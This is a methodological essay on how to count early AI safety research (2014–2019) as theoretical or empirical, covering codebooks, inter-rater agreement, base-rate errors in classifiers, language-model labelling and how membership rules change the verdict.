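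The share of pages spent on experiments is a poor measure of their importance. By that measure, the paper is roughly 10% empirical, since two of its 21 or so pages are about experiments. But proofs take up a lot of space, while a researcher can report weeks of computing in a paragraph. The share also depends on the version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues moved their proofs to a supplement, which makes their main text look more experimental, and Everitt and colleagues published a shorter version of their paper at a conference.

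Each mixed paper can be counted as half theoretical and half empirical. This keeps the total equal to the number of papers and avoids having to measure how much of each paper is empirical. But two pages about a 25-tile grid then count for as much empirical work as ten days of computation on aircraft networks.

A rater can also count a mixed paper twice, once as theoretical and once as empirical. This is the right approach for finding out how many papers contain any experiment. However, the two counts then add up to more than the number of papers, and a small simulation added at a reviewer's request counts as much as a year of laboratory work.

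The last rule is a deletion test, which means checking whether the main claim would hold without the experiments, and whether it would hold without the proofs. Every theorem in the paper by Everitt and colleagues would still hold without the experiments, but without the proofs the paper would show only that some agents did better than others on a few tiny grids.

Their experiments do not test the theorem about quantilisation. The theorem assumes that good situations are common. For example, at least half of all situations must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. On these grids, no more than four tiles in 25 did. The results are also a little odd. Everitt and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which by their own definition should all select the same tiles, because no tile had an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. Yet with one goal tile, the average true reward was 0.378 at the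 lowest threshold and 0.049 at the highest. The program probably didn't match the definition exactly. That mismatch would be a serious problem in an empirical paper, but it doesn't affect the main claims here, which is good evidence that the paper is theoretical.

By the same test, the Reluplex paper is mixed, because it would lose an important claim without either its proofs or its experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* is harder to classify. It has no proofs to remove, and it would keep its main contribution, the set of test worlds, without the results for A2C and Rainbow. It seems sensible to count a benchmark as empirical, since people build one to run experiments, but a codebook should make this rule explicit.

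Here is how the rules apply to the paper by Everitt and colleagues, and what they imply for all six papers together. The page shares are approximate, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* counts as wholly empirical throughout.

| Rule | Everitt and colleagues: theoretical | Everitt and colleagues: empirical | All six: theoretical | All six: empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of pages | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
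| Equal fractions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Both columns | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Deletion test | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Six hand-picked papers can't show what the field was like, but the number counted as empirical ranges from one to three even if everyone agrees on what each paper contains.

To assess the claim that early safety research neglected experiments, it would be best to record both whether a paper contains an experiment and whether its main claim depends on one. Some critics say that safety researchers hardly ran any experiments, and counting the papers that contain one would test that. Others would say that the experiments were an afterthought, and for that criticism the number of papers whose main claim depends on an experiment matters more.

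### Do toy simulations count?

All the experiments in these six papers used small grids, so a critic could accept every label so far and still say that none of the work was empirical machine learning.

The case for counting them is that the algorithms were real and the researchers could not be sure what would happen. Rainbow had been published only about a month before *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Leike and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train either algorithm to collect even the visible reward. In one world, an opponent guesses which of two boxes the agent will choose and hides the reward in the other. Rainbow learned a strategy there that would have been hard to predict without running the experiment. It kept walking into a wall until the random moves in its training pushed it left or right, which made its choice unpredictable. This worked fairly well until those random moves became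 rare.

Leike and colleagues also argue that small worlds make good tests, because they leave fewer possible explanations for a failure and because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in one is unlikely to be safe somewhere more complicated. Researchers in other parts of machine learning also used simple games as standard tests at the time, and nobody calls their work theoretical.

The case against is that researchers often build a toy world to produce the result they expect. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues say they were not surprised that both algorithms failed the tests with a hidden objective, because neither had any means of dealing with it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the "person" was a program that chose its demonstrations using the researchers' own model of teaching, so the simulation could show that their approximate method worked but not that people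 teach this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also acknowledges that small grids leave out the problems that arise from the complexity of harder tasks. Progress beyond toy worlds was slow. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports solving larger versions of the cooperative game, including one about choosing and cooking a recipe, but describes the work as still far from the real world.

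A reasonable compromise is to count a simulation as empirical machine learning if a learning algorithm ran and the result could have come out differently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* clearly passes. The other two simulations also pass, though they are weaker evidence, and the graphs in *The Off-Switch Game* do not. The rater should also record the size of the experiment. Someone who thinks that only experiments on large modern systems matter can then exclude the gridworlds, but should say that size is the reason. Running only small experiments is a different criticism from running none, and it is much less serious for work from 2017 than it would be for work today.

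### MIRI's machine learning agenda

In 2016 Jessica Taylor and three colleagues at MIRI wrote a second research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". It is hard to classify because its title suggests the kind of work that MIRI's critics say was missing.

Gavin Leech, in his 2020 estimate of how much outsiders had contributed, wrote that "about half" of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on this agenda. He thought the agenda's purpose was to prepare for prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built by extending known methods. If he were right, treating all of MIRI's work as theory about idealised agents would badly misclassify about half of its research since 2016.

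Two people objected in the comments. One had the impression that MIRI never did much work on the agenda, because the key researchers left. The same person said MIRI had done a lot of unpublished work separate from agent foundations, but didn't know whether it was related to the agenda. So Leech's "half" could correctly describe what MIRI planned but be quite wrong about what it produced.

The other commenter, who had written about the agenda for MIRI in 2016, doubted that any of MIRI's major programmes had been about aligning prosaic AGI. On this commenter's reading, the agenda assumed some mixture of the ideas that advanced AI will descend from current machine learning and that working with machine learning concepts will help us understand how to align it. It did not assume that anyone could align a system built by current methods alone. MIRI expected that alignment would still need deep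 new insights into intelligence. In 2018 MIRI described another direction that sounds close to machine learning, but it aimed to find new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks.

Separating a paper's method from its subject resolves part of this dispute. The agenda was about future learning systems, which puts it closer to machine learning than *Logical Induction* is, but that doesn't determine whether researchers would work on it with proofs or experiments. For example, Taylor proposed quantilisation at MIRI, but Everitt and his colleagues at the Australian National University and DeepMind ran a quantilising agent in a grid environment. A rater who counted half of MIRI's work as empirical because of the agenda's title might be counting experiments that never happened.

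The agenda should count as one document of informal argument. Any work that came out of it should count only if it is public, and should be classified by its own method. This will miss any work MIRI did in private.

### What theory was supposed to deliver

Whether doing a lot of theory was a mistake depends on what people could expect to get from it. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote a long assessment of MIRI's theoretical work on what it called "highly reliable agent design", the part of its agent foundations agenda that includes logical uncertainty and decision theory.

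The goal was a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, leaving aside whether any computer could run it efficiently. As Dewey understood the argument, developers without such a description would not really know what they were doing and would probably make mistakes. Even a small mistake in the design of a very powerful system could be catastrophic. He compared the research to basic science, which has often found important truths that nobody could have predicted.

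Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that the danger was real. But he had found no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of this kind to design an AI system or fix a problem in one. AIXI, the best-known example, seemed never to have been used this way, although two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it inspired them. Most AI researchers, including some who took the risks seriously, also did not strongly support the work.

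He thought this research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured and others did relatively little alignment research of other kinds. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10%. He had more hope for training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Even so, he wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of MIRI's theoretical work, partly because hardly anyone else would do it.

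Nate Soares of MIRI replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought Bayesian probability was a better comparison, since it helps people design and understand practical machine learning methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help similarly. He also said MIRI did not choose its problems by matching each one to a particular disaster. Any system that reasons about the physical world will be uncertain about what follows from its own knowledge, so understanding that uncertainty should help with many failures.

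Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would ever apply to real systems, which is partly an empirical question. He said that attempts to apply such descriptions to real AI systems would be very informative and were most likely to make him more optimistic. The theorem about Q-learning was tested this way within about a year and a half. *Logical Induction* came with a suggestion for such a test, but a reader in 2017 could only guess the result.

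Dewey doubted only some of the theory in the grid, and only some of the topics that MIRI had proposed. He noted that AI researchers had shown much more interest in two of the others, how to specify human values and how to make agents accept correction, and that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers found these more promising. *The Off-Switch Game* is about accepting correction, and *Logical Induction* is about logical uncertainty. They share a cell in the grid because both consist of proofs about idealised agents, but Dewey's criticism applies only to *Logical Induction*. To find out how much of the field's theory his criticism covers, a rater would have to record each paper's topic as well as its method and object.

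## Checking that the labels are reliable

Someone could reasonably call Everitt and colleagues' paper on corrupted rewards either theoretical or mixed. When a conclusion about a whole field depends on hundreds of such judgements, readers need to know how often a second person would agree with them.

### From codebook to published labels

Raters should work from a codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels. A codebook for testing the neglect claim has to cover which papers count as safety research, what makes a paper theoretical, empirical or mixed, and how to treat recurring hard cases such as benchmarks and toy simulations. It should also require raters to read past the abstract, since Everitt and colleagues ran experiments that they don't mention in theirs.

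The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the codebook, with an example for each rule.
2. Pilot it on a small random sample, find out why the raters disagreed, and rewrite the rules responsible.
3. Give two raters a fresh set of papers, and have each label them without seeing the other's answers.
4. Measure how often they agreed, before they discuss anything.
5. Settle the disputes by discussion or with a third rater. If this changes a rule, relabel every paper it affects.
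6. Publish the codebook, each rater's original labels, the final labels and the list of rejected papers.

The pilot can matter more than the choice of raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three doctoral students. On one task, the students' agreement was about 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.64 after the instructions were revised with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, though practice may explain part of the gain because the same students relabelled the same texts. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

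*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, needed guidelines that specified whether raters should label only explicit evaluations or implied ones too. The aim rule needs the same clarification, because a paper on decision theory may imply that it is meant to prevent harm without stating it.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label papers at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

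κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each call half the papers theoretical and half empirical, and agree on 80% of the papers. By chance, both would choose "theoretical" for 25% of papers and "empirical" for another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement, and higher values indicate almost perfect agreement.

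The same 80% agreement can mean much less when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each call 10 out of 100 papers theoretical, but never the same paper. They agree on the 80 papers that neither chose. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had DeepSeek models classify 69,290 conference papers as safety, ethics or neither, and used Gemma, a model from a different family, to relabel samples of them. One label recorded whether safety or ethics was at least one of a paper's main goals. DeepSeek and Gemma agreed on this label 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Chance agreement was high because most of the papers that reached this stage did have safety or ethics as a main goal, so both models usually answered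 "yes".

Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement in such cases. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.79 for the same labels. The simplest solution is to publish the number of papers that received each combination of labels, so readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Publishing the counts also lets readers catch mistakes. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two people who each checked 120 of their filtering decisions. But the two agreed on 111 of the 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925, so the figure seems to be raw agreement rather than kappa. If both people accepted about half the papers, kappa would be around 0.85, which is still high.

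### Why rare categories come out too large

Suppose 1% of 10,000 papers are about safety. A classifier catches 90% of the safety papers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other papers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels 5.9% of the papers as safety work, nearly six times the true share, and only 15% of those labels are correct. Its error rates are low for both safety and non-safety papers, but non-safety papers outnumber safety papers 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on them produces many false positives. The problem is worst for the early years, when safety papers were rarest. The 2026 conference study found nine safety papers among 2,701 from 2019, and wrongly flagging 0.3% of the others would produce about eight false positives.

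Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the total. If t is the true share of safety papers, s the share of them that the classifier catches and f the share of other papers that it wrongly flags, then the reported share is

r = st + f(1 − t), so t = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, t = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which recovers the true 1%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If someone had measured f as 4% instead of 5%, the corrected share would be about 2.2%, more than double the true share. If they had measured it as 6%, the corrected share would be negative.

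Error rates also have to come from a mix of papers similar to the one being classified. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword filter on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. It caught 91% of the safety papers but wrongly flagged 41% of the others as safety. But when they ran their safety and ethics keywords together on NeurIPS papers, only 13% matched. Putting 13% and 41% into the formula gives a negative number of safety papers. Many of the wrongly flagged papers were probably ethics papers, which were far more common in the test than at NeurIPS.

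For a rare category, having people check every flagged paper is usually safer. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) did this for research on African languages. Two models sorted 36,494 papers and agreed on about 98% of them, but one flagged 1,630 and the other 2,281. People reviewed the longer list and confirmed 1,902 papers, so 17% of the list was wrong. Using only the shorter list would have missed at least 272 papers. This check can't find papers that both models missed, so someone also needs to read a sample of the unflagged ones.

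Correcting the total doesn't remove the wrong papers from the list, and they can distort the results when someone sorts it by type. Suppose half of the real safety papers in the example are empirical, compared with 90% of the papers flagged by mistake. About 84% of the flagged list will then be empirical, and a reader could conclude that early safety research was mostly empirical, even though most of the empirical papers on the list have nothing to do with safety.

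### What happened when language models did the labelling

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into categories. According to the report, they labelled the papers by hand and used a language model to check the labels. But when a reader questioned the labels, Delaney said that OpenAI's GPT-4o had assigned categories first and staff had then reviewed and changed them. The order matters because someone who sees a suggested label first may be more inclined to accept it, and the two sets of labels are then no longer independent.

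The reader found two papers that the model had wrongly labelled as interpretability research in its published output, but staff had already moved both to other categories in the final list. The reader also estimated that the list missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other companies.

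Two wrong labels would have changed interpretability's share of the 80 papers by 2.5 percentage points. The missing papers were probably a bigger problem. No measure of agreement would have revealed them, or a bug in the code that collected the papers. IAPS's summary page for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives an earlier total of 61 papers, from before staff fixed the bug.

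A newcomer to the field built the citation-based database of safety papers since 2020 and went further by having Anthropic's Claude read and tag the papers. Claude read only the roughly 3,000 candidates that it confidently classified as safety research. This should reduce the number of wrongly included papers, but it probably also excludes many of the borderline papers that people argue about. Readers soon found that papers were missing, including everything from the online journal Distill.

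The newcomer switched partway through from Claude Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 to save money, and Sonnet did about 70% of the work. The write-up doesn't compare the two models' labels with each other or with a person's. A difference between two groups of papers could therefore come from which model labeled them. The database is useful for finding papers, which was its purpose, but its totals are weak evidence about the field.

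In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used keywords and OpenAI models to select 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI. They don't describe checking this selection against human labels, so readers have no error rates to correct the total with.

For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research used a language model to filter more than 3,000 links and assign them to research areas. The team found "systematic omissions" and reclassified the remaining links by hand. Even after this work and a review of the draft by outside experts, a commenter found three invented paper titles and a nonexistent critique with a placeholder for a web address.

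### How closely models agree with people

Recent studies disagree about how far to trust models as raters, largely because they asked for different kinds of judgement. Roytburg and Miller's model matched their two human raters on 91% and 94% of papers when deciding whether a paper was mainly about safety or ethics. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 between a model and two of the authors on the type of method a research idea used. That label is fairly close to "theoretical or empirical", so the result is encouraging. But the two authors were auditing the model's answers, and if they saw those answers before judging for themselves, that may have raised agreement.

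Raters agree much less on vaguer questions. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people rated the relevance of 280 papers to a review and reached a kappa of 0.31. Agreement between people and models ranged from −0.008 to 0.172. Raters applying the usefulness rule face a similar question, so their agreement will probably be low too.

A model can also give consistent labels while following the wrong definition. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that models may use the general meaning of a term, learned in training, even when the instructions define it differently. This is a particular danger with "AI safety", because a model asked to apply the motive rule might flag whatever sounds like safety research today. One test is to give the model a deliberately different definition and see whether its labels change.

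High agreement between two models is limited evidence that their labels are correct, since they may make the same mistakes. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.835 between two automated raters on 257 papers, and cautions that agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The raters gave identical labels to 90% of papers from a language-processing conference but only 69% of those from machine learning more broadly. Someone classifying early safety research should likewise report agreement separately for the early years and for each type of paper.

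### Which errors more raters can fix

Adding raters helps correct occasional mistakes, such as overlooking an experiment in an appendix. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Adding raters helps much less if they all make the same mistake. Silva and Oduro used two models to decide which papers to keep, and a human reviewer checked 30 papers on which the models disagreed. The reviewer disagreed with the main model on 18 of them, and in all 18 cases the model had kept a paper that the reviewer would have dropped. The models had been told to keep a paper when unsure, so adding more models with the same instructions would probably add more errors of the same kind.

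Adding more raters also cannot reconcile two studies that define safety differently. Silva and Oduro compared labels for 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety research, and found that only 27% counted as safety under the narrower definition in *Whose Safety?*. Much of the rest went into a separate class for reliability and explainable AI. The raters within each study could have agreed perfectly and still produced these totals.

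When a rule is unclear, people who understand a paper equally well can apply it differently. Riedel and Steinhardt knew the same facts about Hendrycks's robustness papers and still disagreed about including them. A majority vote would only show which reading of the rule was more popular. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed much more on texts that people also disagreed about, so running several models is an easy way to find the papers where the rule needs clarifying.

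Some papers will stay ambiguous however carefully the codebook is written, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 30 are clearly empirical, 50 are clearly theoretical, and raters could defend either label for the other 20. The empirical share is then between 30% and 50%, however the rule is read. That is enough to reject a claim that less than a quarter of the papers were empirical, but not to decide whether the share was below 40%.

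## How the choices reverse the verdict

Two raters can apply their codebooks without error and still reach opposite conclusions about early safety research if the codebooks have different criteria for which papers count. Several counts cover 2019, and their totals for that year differ widely.

| Membership rule | Who counted what | Papers in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Riedel and Deibel, technical papers from safety organisations | 73 |
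| Motive | Riedel and Deibel, technical papers from all organisations | 92 |
| Subject, narrow list | The 2026 count of three machine learning conferences | 9 |
| Subject, wide list | ETO, English-language articles of all kinds | Roughly 3,200 to 4,900 |

ETO has not published a total for 2019 alone, so the last row is an estimate. Its lower end is based on DailyAI's yearly figures and its upper end on American output. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles from American organisations for 2019 to 2024, with growth of 66%, so steady growth would mean about 1,500 in 2019. The American share of all safety articles is 40% in ETO's report on 2017 to 2022 and 30% in its report on 2018 to 2023. Those shares would put the 2019 world total between 3,700 and 4,900.

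The largest total is more than 350 times the smallest. Nobody seems to have published a 2019 total under the aim rule or the usefulness rule, and none of the totals in the table separates theory from experiment. To see how the rules affect the verdict, one has to label actual papers.

### Twenty works under six rules

The twenty works below, all discussed in earlier sections, were chosen because they are famous or hard to classify. They illustrate how the rules work but are not a representative sample, so the percentages that follow are not estimates for early safety research as a whole.

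| | Theoretical | Mixed | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motive declared or fairly easy to infer** | *Superintelligence* (2014); MIRI's first agenda (2014); "Research Priorities" (2015); "Concrete Problems" (2016); *Logical Induction* (2016); *The Off-Switch Game* (2016); *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016); Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards (2017) | Learning from human preferences (2017); *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017); "Feature Visualization" (2017) |
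| **Borderline** | Kleinberg and colleagues on risk scores (2016); Gilmer and colleagues on attacks (2018) | Hardt and colleagues on fair lending (2016); Reluplex (2017); Achiam and colleagues on safe robots (2017) | Szegedy and colleagues (2014); Zeiler and Fergus (2014); Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) |

Some of these labels are debatable. Gilmer and colleagues ran tests, but their main claim rests on argument. "Feature Visualization" is in the top row mostly because of who wrote it. The papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Zeiler and Fergus circulated in 2013, but are dated here by conference year.

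Each rule then selects from the table as follows:

- The motive rule takes the whole top row.
- Riedel and Deibel's "written anyway" test, applied strictly, also drops "Feature Visualization" and the paper on human preferences.
- A subject list based on MIRI's agenda and "Concrete Problems" takes the top row without "Feature Visualization", and adds Achiam and colleagues, who worked on safe exploration.
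- A subject list based on Toner and Acharya's search terms takes everything except *Logical Induction* and the two fairness papers.
- The aim rule takes the top row, on the assumption that worried authors meant to prevent harm, and every borderline work except the three experiments.
- For the usefulness rule, each work gets the helpfulness score that Critch gave its area, with extinction as the risk. Eleven of the twenty fit one of the areas, at least roughly.

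The last three columns give the empirical share if a rater counts mixed papers as theoretical, as half empirical, or as empirical.

| Rule | Theoretical, mixed, empirical | Mixed as theoretical | Half each | Mixed as empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive, with the "written anyway" test | 7, 2, 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Motive | 7, 2, 3 | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Subject, topics of 2014 to 2016 | 7, 3, 2 | 17% | 29% | 42% |
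| Subject, topics of 2018 | 7, 4, 6 | 35% | 47% | 59% |
| Aim | 9, 5, 3 | 18% | 32% | 47% |
| Usefulness, in Critch's points | 13, 7, 19 | 49% | 58% | 67% |

Judging mixed papers one at a time, by their main claim or by a deletion test, gives a result between those in the outer columns. The right-hand column also shows the result of classifying papers only by whether they contain an experiment.

Depending on how the same twenty works are classified, the empirical share ranges from 10% to 67%. Experiments are the majority in only three of the eighteen cells, but a critic and a defender could each pick a defensible cell and think it settles the question.

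Moving from the motive rule to the aim rule adds five works but lowers the empirical share from 25% to 18% if mixed papers count as theoretical. The best-known outside experiments aimed to understand image classifiers or make them more accurate, so the aim rule excludes them. Outside researchers who stated an aim of preventing harm tended, in this sample, to include proofs in their work.

The usefulness row is the least stable. Critch did not mean the scores as weights for single papers, and two interpretability works account for 16 of the 39 points. Someone who thought that pictures of what image classifiers detect had done no more good than robustness research would give each of those two works 1 point instead of 8. The empirical share would then be 20%, 34% or 48%.

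Another choice, rarely mentioned, is whether a plan for research counts as research. The seven theoretical works in the top row include a book and three agendas. ETO's definition ordinarily excludes agendas, and Cotra doubted that calling the book, *Superintelligence*, theoretical research meant much. Without those four works, the motive rule gives 38%, 50% or 63%, so the share can pass one half without admitting any outsiders. The remaining works are a fairer basis for judging how researchers spent their working time, but they leave out the documents that most influenced what those researchers worked on.

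### How many outside papers it takes

The sample has more works by worried authors than borderline works, which is misleading because borderline papers are far more numerous in the literature. A little algebra shows what happens when borderline papers are the larger group.

Suppose authors with a declared motive wrote T theoretical papers, E empirical ones and M mixed ones, and that a rater counts a share w of the mixed papers as empirical. There are also BT theoretical and BE empirical borderline papers, and the membership rule admits a fraction f of each. (A rater can divide mixed borderline papers between BT and BE using the same w.) Empirical work is then the majority if

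E + wM + f·BE > T + (1 − w)M + f·BT

Moving the terms with f to one side gives, as long as BE is larger than BT,

f > (T − E + (1 − 2w)M) / (BE − BT)

The fraction divides theory's lead among the worried authors by experiment's lead among everyone else. As an invented example, suppose T is 40, E is 25, M is 15, and the rater counts mixed papers as theoretical, so w is 0. Theory then leads by 30. If borderline experimental papers outnumber borderline theoretical ones by 3,000, the verdict reverses once f exceeds 30/3,000, or 1%.

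Suppose, for instance, that there are 3,500 borderline experiments and 500 borderline theory papers. Admitting 1% of each adds 35 experiments and 5 theory papers, which brings both categories to 60. One more experiment then makes empirical work the majority. A single loose search term could admit that many borderline papers.

The treatment of mixed papers matters most when few borderline papers are included. With no borderline papers, changing w from 0 to 1 moves the empirical share from 31% to 50%. If the rule admits a tenth of them, the same change only moves it from 78% to 81%. The classification of papers like the one by Everitt and colleagues therefore makes little difference to raters who include adversarial examples, but it still matters to raters who apply the motive rule.

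When theory starts ahead, admitting more borderline papers can make experiments the majority only if more of those papers are empirical than theoretical. If mixed papers count as theoretical, the sample doesn't meet this condition, because its borderline row has five theoretical works and three empirical ones. If mixed papers count as empirical, the row has two theoretical works and six empirical ones, and admitting half of it produces a tie.

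The actual literature looks much more like the invented numbers than like the sample. By November 2019, security researcher Nicholas Carlini's guide to adversarial examples (Carlini 2018) linked to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers on them. If nine in ten of those were empirical, which is a guess, empirical papers would outnumber theoretical ones by at least 800 on this topic alone. Even if all of the roughly 360 items in the core of Riedel and Deibel's database were theoretical, a rule that also admitted 45% of Carlini's list would make the field mostly empirical. The core actually includes experiments and governance papers, so this assumption strongly favors the neglect claim.

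The core starts in 2016 and covers only safety organisations, so the true number of papers by worried authors is somewhat larger. But even if none of those papers contained experiments, there would have to be more than twice as many as the core contains before adding all of Carlini's list would leave the verdict unchanged. Under a wide subject rule, then, the decision about whether to count work on adversarial examples largely determines the verdict, regardless of what is in the papers by the worried authors, whom the claim is about.

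### Before and after 2017

The neglect claim covers 2014 to 2019 as one period, but the top row of the sample changes sharply at the start of 2017. None of the eight works from 2014 to 2016 is purely empirical, and one is mixed. Of the four from 2017 to 2019, three are empirical and the other is mixed. The empirical share therefore rises from 0% to 75%, or from 13% to 100% if mixed works count as empirical.

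This large change may not be real, because the later share is based on only four works. Critch's recommended reading on agent foundations includes four more later works by people worried about AI. One is a 2017 paper on decision theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, and the other three are from 2019, including "Embedded Agency" and "Risks from Learned Optimization". All four rest on proof or argument, so adding them lowers the later share to between 38% and 50%. Critch's list for preference learning has another four works, from 2018 and 2019, by researchers with a similar motive, and three of them are experimental. Adding those as well raises the share to between 50% and 58%.

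The same lists add one theoretical work to the earlier half, which leaves its share at 11% or less. The two periods therefore differ in every version of the sample, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which reading list is used. A critic's claim would be much better supported if it covered 2014 to 2016 rather than 2014 to 2019.

Other evidence on timing is mixed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews 172 papers on value alignment and separates those that argue about how to think about the problem from those that develop a particular technique. The balance between the two varied from year to year with no clear trend. This is a weak test of the shift, because a technique can be developed without an experiment and the review also covers later years. But it gives some reason not to assume that every part of the field became steadily more practical.

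A 2026 genealogy of safety research directions places the turn toward work on real models in 2020 and 2021, whereas Ngo has it starting around the end of 2015. Its compiler collected 323 dated events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as foundings, grants, papers and public statements, and sorted them into 18 directions. From 2013 to 2016 the largest direction was "macrostrategy", meaning broad reasoning about global risks, with 10 of the 27 events that did not involve money. From 2017 to 2019 the largest was building up the field, with 10 events, and governance had four.

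The two dates probably measure different things. The compiler lists interpretability as emerging as a separate direction in 2020, three years after "Feature Visualization". The last event listed for reward modelling is the paper on human preferences, although work on reward modelling continued for years under another name. A direction appears in an event list once it has organisations and a label, whereas Ngo was describing when people started the work. The compiler also warns that the number of events reflects how thoroughly someone searched for them.

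For 2014 to 2019, the genealogy is most useful as evidence that much of what people did was neither theory nor experiment. Between 2017 and 2019, they were founding institutes, training newcomers and writing about policy. Classifying all of that as theory because it isn't experimental makes the field look much more mathematical than it was.

### Papers, authors, money and citations

The empirical share is higher if one counts author credits instead of papers. In the top row of the sample, the theoretical works have 23 author credits, the mixed ones 9 and the empirical ones 17. That makes the empirical share 35%, 44% or 53%, compared with 25%, 33% or 42% by papers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* alone has eight authors, while *Superintelligence* has one. If experiments generally need larger teams, a count of papers understates how many people were running them. Some people have several credits, so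 there are fewer individuals than credits.

Counting people also reduces the weight of prolific writers. Stuart Armstrong has 154 items in Kirchner and colleagues' collection but would count as one person. Critch estimated in 2020 that MIRI, with a relatively small staff working on agent foundations, had produced around half of all progress in the area.

Classifying by money gives yet another result, mostly because of one grant. According to the genealogy, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 money was general support for OpenAI. A rater who classifies money by what the recipient mainly did would count at least 69% of that year's spending as experimental work on machine learning. Another rater could exclude the grant because OpenAI was free to spend it on making AI more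 capable, which would leave $13.2 million. We cannot tell from the grant's description which rater is closer to the truth.

Counting citations favours experiments most, at least if borderline papers are included. Riedel and Deibel warn that papers on the edge of their subject have wider audiences and can dominate citation counts. Toner and Acharya report that Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples had more than 6,000 citations by early 2022. If the twelve works in the top row were all theoretical and had 300 citations each (an invented figure), including that one borderline paper would still mean that 63% of the citations went to empirical work.

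ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general. ETO defines safety broadly, so the higher average largely reflects topics like explainable AI and fairness. It isn't evidence that other researchers were reading MIRI's proofs.

None of these units suits every purpose. Cotra's comparison used hours of work and shares of credit, and author credits are the closest of the four to hours. Money is better for judging donors. Citations mostly measure how much a paper was discussed, which is a poor guide to what people neglected.

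### What "neglected" means

Even a perfect count would not settle whether experiments were neglected, because "neglected" can mean that they were a small share of the work, that there were few of them in absolute terms, or that there were fewer than the problem required.

In a growing field, the number of experiments can easily rise while their share of all papers stays the same. If a community publishes 5 experiments among 20 papers one year and 40 among 160 a few years later, the share is still 25%, but there are eight times as many experiments. Someone who wanted more experimental results should be much happier, while someone who objected to how the community divides its time has the same complaint as before.

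Critch's neglect scores, which measure need, give agent foundations 9 out of 10 for 2015 and out-of-distribution robustness 5. Critch argues that companies were always going to pay for robustness because they can't sell AI products that fail in new conditions, while academic work on agent foundations had hardly grown. The robustness score doesn't apply directly to adversarial examples, because that area covers unfamiliar conditions rather than deliberate attacks.

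On this comparison, theory was the more neglected of the two, which is the reverse of the usual claim. But one pair of areas isn't enough to generalise from. Interpretability, which is mostly experimental, scores 8 for 2015. Critch discloses having co-written *Logical Induction*, so it isn't surprising that Critch saw more need for agent foundations than most people did. Cotra, by contrast, thought the vast majority of the technical work still needed was empirical. They would disagree about what the field had neglected even if they were given the same list of papers.

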